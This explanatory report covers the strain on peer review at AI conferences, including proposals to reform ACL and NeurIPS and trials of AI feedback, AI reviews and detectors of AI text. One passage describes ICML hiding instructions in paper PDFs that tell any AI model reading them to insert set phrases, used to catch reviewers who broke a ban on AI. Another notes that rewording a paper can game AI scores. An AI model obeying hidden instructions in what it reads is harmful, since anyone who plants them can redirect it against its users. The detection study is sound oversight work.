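Reiter, writing in July 2026, expects ARR to collapse unless it changes. He argues that choosing the right change requires deciding what ACL's conferences are for, and he considers four possible purposes.

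If researchers go mainly to meet and talk, the conferences could follow most sciences and accept lightly reviewed two-page abstracts, leaving serious papers to journals. If the purpose is to improve people's CVs, Reiter sees no reason to volunteer his time. If it is to guarantee that every accepted paper is good science, he thinks the task has become impossible, because nobody can review 17,000 papers well in three months, and that selective journals would do it better.

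The fourth possibility is that the conferences should accept important new ideas, even if that means accepting many poor papers too. As evidence, Reiter cites ACL's Test-of-Time award, which honours papers that proved influential after 10 or 25 years. None of the 2026 winners had received a best-paper award when they came out, and one was by a master's student at a student workshop. If committees cannot recognise such papers in advance, a higher acceptance rate makes rejecting them less likely.

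Only the guarantee of quality requires labor-intensive reviewing, so Reiter would reduce the work involved. He would use two reviewers instead of three, drop or shorten the rebuttal, and stop separating main conference papers from those in *Findings*, a companion publication for accepted papers not in the main program. At ARR in May 2026, two reviews per paper would have lowered the average load from 4.8 reviews to 3.2, below the January load. Decisions would become more random. If reviews were as noisy as in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between two committees' average scores would fall from 0.55 to 0.45.

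Reiter hopes that lower prestige would also drive away people who only want a line on their CV. This might help ACL but make things worse for other highly ranked conferences, since these people would still need publications and would submit their papers there instead. Doctoral students who have already planned their careers around ACL papers would lose some of the value of their work. A reader of Reiter's post added that reviews also help train the next generation of scientists, including those whose papers are rejected, a purpose Reiter had left out. Much of that training would be lost if reviewing took less effort.

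### Splitting up the conference

A single conference now tries to serve all of these purposes. In *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose separating them. A single worldwide system would review papers in rolling cycles. Authors would present accepted work at regional meetings of 50 to 200 people, and an online platform would connect the regions.

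Chen and colleagues base their case partly on travel. They estimate that flights to NeurIPS 2024 by 3,836 first authors produced 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about two tonnes each. That is more than Vancouver, the host city, emits in a day. Long flights and visas also keep some researchers away. They expect more than 90% of attendees at a regional meeting to come from the region.

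Under the plan, the roughly 26,400 people who registered for NeurIPS in 2025 would fill 132 meetings of 200 people or 528 meetings of 50. Each meeting would need organisers from the same community that already lacks reviewers. A researcher in Nairobi or Lima might find it easier to attend a meeting but harder to meet the leading people in the field, who would mostly be at meetings in North America, Europe and East Asia. An online platform can show talks to everyone, but it does not easily reproduce chance conversations.

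The more basic difficulty for peer review is that the papers would still need reviewers. A worldwide rolling system would resemble a larger ARR, with the same shortage. It could reduce the work indirectly, because conferences could accept more papers than one venue can hold. If 80% of rejected papers are resubmitted, raising the acceptance rate from 25% to 40% lowers the average number of review rounds per paper from 2.5 to 1.9, which means 23% fewer reviews. That calculation assumes that authors submit the same papers as before, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues would expect a lower bar to attract weaker ones.

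ICML has taken a smaller step in this direction by publishing accepted papers whose authors do not attend, though these papers get no poster or talk. The NeurIPS Journal Track does the reverse by letting journal papers be presented at the conference.

Publishing without presenting helps people who cannot get a visa or afford the trip, and it lets a conference accept more papers than it has room to present. It also makes acceptance more valuable to anyone who mainly wants the publication, because they need not pay for flights and a hotel. In the model by Bergstrom and Gross, a higher net reward brings in more submissions, including weak ones. A paper without a poster may also have few readers, and an audience was one of the main things a conference could offer authors.

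## AI in reviewing and in policing papers

An AI system can write a report on a paper in minutes, often for less than a dollar. Conferences now use AI at several points in the review process. Some of these uses have no influence on the decision, while others can get a paper rejected before any reviewer has read it.

| Use | Example | What goes in | Who sees the output | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
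| Feedback to authors | Google's Paper Assistant Tool, ICLR 2027 | A draft paper | The authors | Nothing |
| Help for reviewers | Feedback tool, ICLR 2025 | A paper and a finished review, without its scores | The reviewer and the program chairs | Nothing, and the reviewer may ignore it |
| Full AI review | AAAI 2026 | A paper | Authors, reviewers and chairs | Nothing alone, but chairs may take it into account |
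| Full AI review | AISTATS 2027 | A paper | Authors first, then reviewers and area chairs | Same |
| Screening | Position papers, NeurIPS 2026 | A paper's text | The chairs | Can lead to desk rejection |

### Feedback before submission

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) looks for errors in a draft and suggests improvements. It divides the paper into parts, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, searches the web to check for invented papers and theorems, and then merges the resulting reports. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain why they did not simply run a model many times on the whole paper. If each run listed ten possible faults and had a 10% chance of including a serious real one, an author would have to check about 100 items to find it.

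Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, in November 2025 and at ICML in January 2026. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey answered by 124 STOC authors and 733 ICML authors, more than 90% of each group found the comments very or mostly helpful. About 12% of the STOC respondents said that PAT had found theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix. At ICML, 35% of respondents with theoretical results said the same (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Among ICML respondents with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments.

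Only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors thought the comments were mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Many authors evidently found it worth sorting through false criticisms to get the useful ones. The surveys drew fewer than one response for every five papers, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. The pilots also had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether PAT improved a paper's chances.

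Wang and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, which gives better evidence that authors act on AI comments. Personalised AI feedback raised the share of papers revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. The effect was larger for authors with less access to established feedback networks. However, revisions do not always improve a paper, and the experiment did not involve conference decisions.

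ICLR let each of its 2027 authors use PAT on one paper during a week in September 2026. Reviewers and chairs cannot see PAT's comments. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that such tools could make reviewing harder, because a weak paper takes longer to recognise once its obvious mistakes have been fixed.

### Help for human reviewers

The ICLR 2025 tool commented on reviews after people had written them. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the tool compared it with the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly divided 11,553 papers into three groups, in which the tool was to comment on all, half or none of a paper's reviews.

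Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews chosen for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, and the others by seven. Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues took these 100 reviews from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The new versions were probably also longer, and the NeurIPS 2022 study showed that length alone can raise a review's rating.

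The feedback had small effects on the rest of the process. Authors' rebuttals were 6% longer. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. The tool probably made some reviews more specific, but it gave reviewers more to do. In surveys and interviews for *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who had received the feedback also raised concerns about fairness and accountability.

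ARR has a similar tool, REVAS. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), it checks reviews for ten of the 17 lazy objections listed in ARR's guidelines, including complaints that a method is too simple or that results are not surprising. This could protect careful papers with modest findings if reviewers act on its feedback.

Most reviewers who use AI choose their own tools, and conferences differ in what they allow. CVPR banned AI in reviewing for 2026. CHI permits help with wording only, while ARR also accepts tools that help check proofs. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose any AI use and take responsibility for the result, but did not forbid any particular use.

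*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes ICML's 2026 test of two policies on AI use by reviewers. The conservative policy banned AI altogether, while the permissive one let reviewers use it to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors accepted either policy for 16,877 papers, and ICML moved a random tenth of them to the conservative policy.

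| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 59% | 37% |

The policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or confidence. Area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues controlled for review length. They also compared reviewers of the same papers who had been randomly assigned to different policies. Those under the permissive policy again wrote slightly longer reviews, but area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

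The experiment measured the effect of a rule, which many reviewers ignored. A rough estimate of the effect of AI use itself is

effect of AI use on a score = difference in scores ÷ difference in AI use

The data are consistent with scores up to about 0.05 points higher under the permissive policy. The share of reviews that the detector, Pangram, classified as human-written differed by 22 percentage points between the policies. Dividing 0.05 by 0.22 gives 0.23, so AI could have raised the scores of the reviews it affected by almost a quarter of a point without the experiment detecting it. That would matter for a paper near the cutoff. The estimate is crude because Pangram makes mistakes and cannot detect when a reviewer asked AI to explain a paper but wrote the review unaided.

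In an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and chairs, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The true figures may be higher, because ICML had excluded those already caught and others may not have wanted to admit it. Reviewers who explained why they had broken the rules often mentioned heavy workloads and unclear boundaries.

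About 76% of reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and the same share said it improved their reviews. The time saving is plausible, but the area chairs' ratings give little support for the claim about quality. A NeurIPS 2026 trial should give a clearer answer. According to NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, the trial assigns volunteers to AI help with structured guidance, AI help without it, or no AI, and logs what they ask the AI. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them.

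### AI reviews beside human ones

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave all 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, in addition to at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could search for earlier work and run code to test calculations, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final version. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

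The AI reviews did not replace any human reviews, so they saved AAAI no reviewing time. People would have needed about 69,000 hours to write that many reviews, at three hours each.

AAAI's AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, but senior committee members and area chairs could use the comments when deciding which papers to send to the second phase. Authors could answer the AI review in a rebuttal only if their paper advanced, so a false criticism might have counted against a paper in the first phase before its authors could correct it.

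Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about a single review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. They rated AI reviews 0.38 points worse for dwelling on minor issues and 0.22 worse for making technical errors.

The overall averages may exaggerate the AI's advantage because the two kinds of review had different mixes of raters. Ordinary reviewers supplied about two-thirds of the responses on AI reviews, while authors supplied about two-thirds of those on human reviews. Authors have more reason to resent a human review that gave them a low score, and they did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

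Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. These answers support using AI as an additional check more than as a substitute for a reviewer.

For 2027, AISTATS has adopted a narrower version, in which an AI reviews every submission for factual correctness only. Human reviewers write their reports without seeing the AI review. Under the conference's schedule, authors received the AI and human reviews on 16 November 2026, a week before the discussion, when reviewers and area chairs could also see the AI review. This order keeps the first human reviews independent and lets authors point out false criticisms early. The AI review could still sway reviewers during the discussion, as other reviewers' scores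 do. AISTATS will announce its decisions on 20 January 2027.

EMNLP 2026 is comparing several AI review systems, whose reports are shown only to authors after the rebuttal. The comparison aims to measure usefulness and factual accuracy, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026). In the ICML survey, 54% of respondents supported some kind of trial of fully automated reviews, and 30% opposed using them at all.

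### Testing an AI reviewer

In an early test at The Web Conference 2025, the judgements of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, were close to random. Newer models are much better at finding mistakes, which is one part of reviewing. Jayaram and colleagues tested AI systems on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors in a single pass, and PAT, using the same model, found 90%. The best system in the original 2025 version of the test had found 21%, though under stricter marking.

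This test counted the errors the model found but not its false alarms. A conference would also need to know how often the system flags a correct proof as wrong, which was among the most common complaints in the PAT pilots. The errors had also already led to public corrections or retractions, so some of them might have been in the model's training data.

Judging whether a paper deserves acceptance is a different task. Neither PAT nor the AAAI system gives scores, so their pilots cannot show how well AI would do it. One obvious check is whether a model gives the same paper the same score twice. The earlier model of review noise shows why passing that check is not enough. Suppose an AI score is

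x = q + b + e

where q is the paper's quality, b is the model's lasting misjudgement of that paper, and e is an error that changes from run to run. Averaging many runs removes most of e but none of b. A model with no e at all would repeat itself perfectly. If b varied as much as the error in one human review at NeurIPS 2014, the model would still be only as accurate as one human reviewer, however many times the conference ran it.

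AI reviewers can also be tested on how well they predict human decisions, but the usual measure, the share of papers on which the decisions match, is misleading because most papers are rejected. The two human committees at NeurIPS 2021 agreed on 77% of papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have matched either committee about as often. A better measure is the share of accepted papers that the AI would also accept if it had to accept the same number. The second human committee accepted about half of the papers that the first accepted.

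A model that matched this standard could still be reproducing human prejudices, such as a preference for work from famous universities, while a model that fell short might be wrong or might have detected a faulty proof that the committee missed. A conference could distinguish these cases by asking specialists to check the disputed papers closely, or by comparing the model's choices with what later proved correct and useful.

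AI scores are also easy to manipulate, because rewording a paper can raise its score without any change to the research. Human reviewers respond to presentation too, but authors cannot try out dozens of versions on them before the deadline. If a conference used one model for every paper, that model's weaknesses would affect all authors in the same way, a danger Cortes and Lawrence saw in a perfectly consistent review process.

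### Screening papers for AI text

For its 2026 conference, ICLR allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it, but treated invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. It used software to compare the references in each paper with bibliographic databases and the web. The chairs found that the software often flagged real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English.

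Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs checked them again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR rejected papers with references confirmed to be invented and let authors appeal. These cases were among its 779 desk rejections, but the program chairs give no separate count. The program chairs also ran AI-text detectors on the papers, but only to alert area chairs to possible problems. An invented reference is better evidence than a detector's score because anyone can check whether the cited work exists. However, checking references misses AI-written papers whose references are real.

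The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 relied much more on a detector, Pangram. Position papers argue for a view about the field, and the track's rules required people to write them and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18%), mainly because of Pangram's results. They asked for proof that another 123 had been written within the rules.

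Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share that it classes as AI-generated. The chairs shortened the passages from around 300 words to about 100, which made it less likely that a little AI text would condemn a long stretch of human writing. They then applied these rules:

- They rejected 77 papers because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text.
- They rejected 79 with at least 80% flagged and further grounds for suspicion, such as an author with several solo papers or another rejected paper.
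- They rejected 22 with at least 50% flagged whose authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.
- Authors of the other 123 papers, with between 80% and 90% flagged, had to supply a version history showing that AI had not added any substantive content.

Audits by Pangram and others put the rate of false accusations below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one among the track's 969 papers. The chairs also ran Pangram, with its usual longer passages, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT. It did not class half or more of any paper as AI-generated. With no errors in 159 papers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 18 of the 969.

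The evidence is weaker for papers that people wrote and AI then polished, as the rules allowed. The chairs asked an AI model to proofread or lightly edit ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none of them, but with so small a sample the true rate of false flags could be as high as one in four. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews and found that they often classed AI-polished human writing as AI-written. Requiring most of a paper's passages to be flagged protects authors from isolated errors, but not if the whole paper was edited in a style that misleads the detector.

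The thresholds also let some AI writing through. The chairs generated ten papers with ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text in only seven of them.

Even a perfect detector would not settle whether to reject a paper. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, distinguishes authors who leave most of the thinking to AI from those who have their own ideas and let AI write them up. If the first group makes up a share p_B of all authors and the second a share p_C, then with a nearly perfect detector

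chance that a flagged paper comes from the first group ≈ p_B ÷ (p_B + p_C)

Suppose 40% of authors use AI and submit unacceptable papers, 20% use AI and submit acceptable ones, and the rest write without AI. A paper flagged for AI use then has a two-thirds chance of being unacceptable. If wrongly rejecting an acceptable paper does twice as much harm as accepting an unacceptable one, rejection is worthwhile only when that chance is above two-thirds, so this case is exactly on the boundary. If the second group grows to 25% while the first stays at 40%, the chance falls to 62% and the conference should not reject on the flag alone.

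These shares are guesses, and Jessica leans towards using detectors for now because there are so many poor AI-written papers. The NeurIPS chairs had a simpler case because both groups had broken the track's rules. They argued that reviewers should not have to work out which authors had checked their AI text. Whether authors checked it matters much more at a conference that allows AI writing.

A conversation can test whether authors understand their papers, whoever wrote the text. In TMLR's trial with ten papers headed for desk rejection, the editor managed to speak with authors from seven. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that three of these papers had authors who could not answer even basic questions, such as what a symbol meant. The test is hard to cheat, but even ten-minute conversations about each of the 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026 would have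 taken more than 3,200 hours.

### Catching reviewers who use AI

Authors at ICLR 2026 also suspected their reviewers of using AI. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews he received and asked for help on social media. Pangram's developers then scanned the conference's reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, which would be about 16,000 reviews. Jayaram and colleagues call this a violation of ICLR's policies, but ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it.

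ICLR ran two detectors of its own and told area chairs which reviews both had classed as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. The ICLR chairs had warned that false claims or invented references in a review could get the reviewer's own papers rejected. The policy does not penalize sound reviews, even if AI helped to write them.

ICML punished the use of AI itself, but only by reviewers who had agreed not to use it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught them without a text detector. They hid instructions in each PDF, where a person would not normally see them, telling any AI model given the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They also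 read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was commenting on them.

The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people and removed those reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were serving because of papers they had submitted, and ICML rejected those papers, 497 in total. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false accusation across all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. By comparison, a text detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have wrongly flagged about 50 of the roughly 53,000 reviews, assuming that people had written nearly all of them.

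ICML's hidden instructions avoid false accusations but miss most violations. They flagged 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, while 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. If the survey is representative, ICML caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the rule. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the AI's text or by asking only for an explanation of the paper, and some models did not follow the instructions. Now that the method is public, anyone can also find and remove the instructions.

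Some survey respondents would prefer a different policy on AI use if reviewers could not be relied on to follow their first choice, but they disagreed about what it should be. Some wanted a complete ban, because any permitted use tends to expand. Others would allow broad use and judge only the quality of the review, because an unenforceable ban penalises honest reviewers. When Kim and colleagues asked how conferences could help reviewers write good reviews and take responsibility for them, the most common request was for fewer papers per reviewer and papers that better match their expertise.
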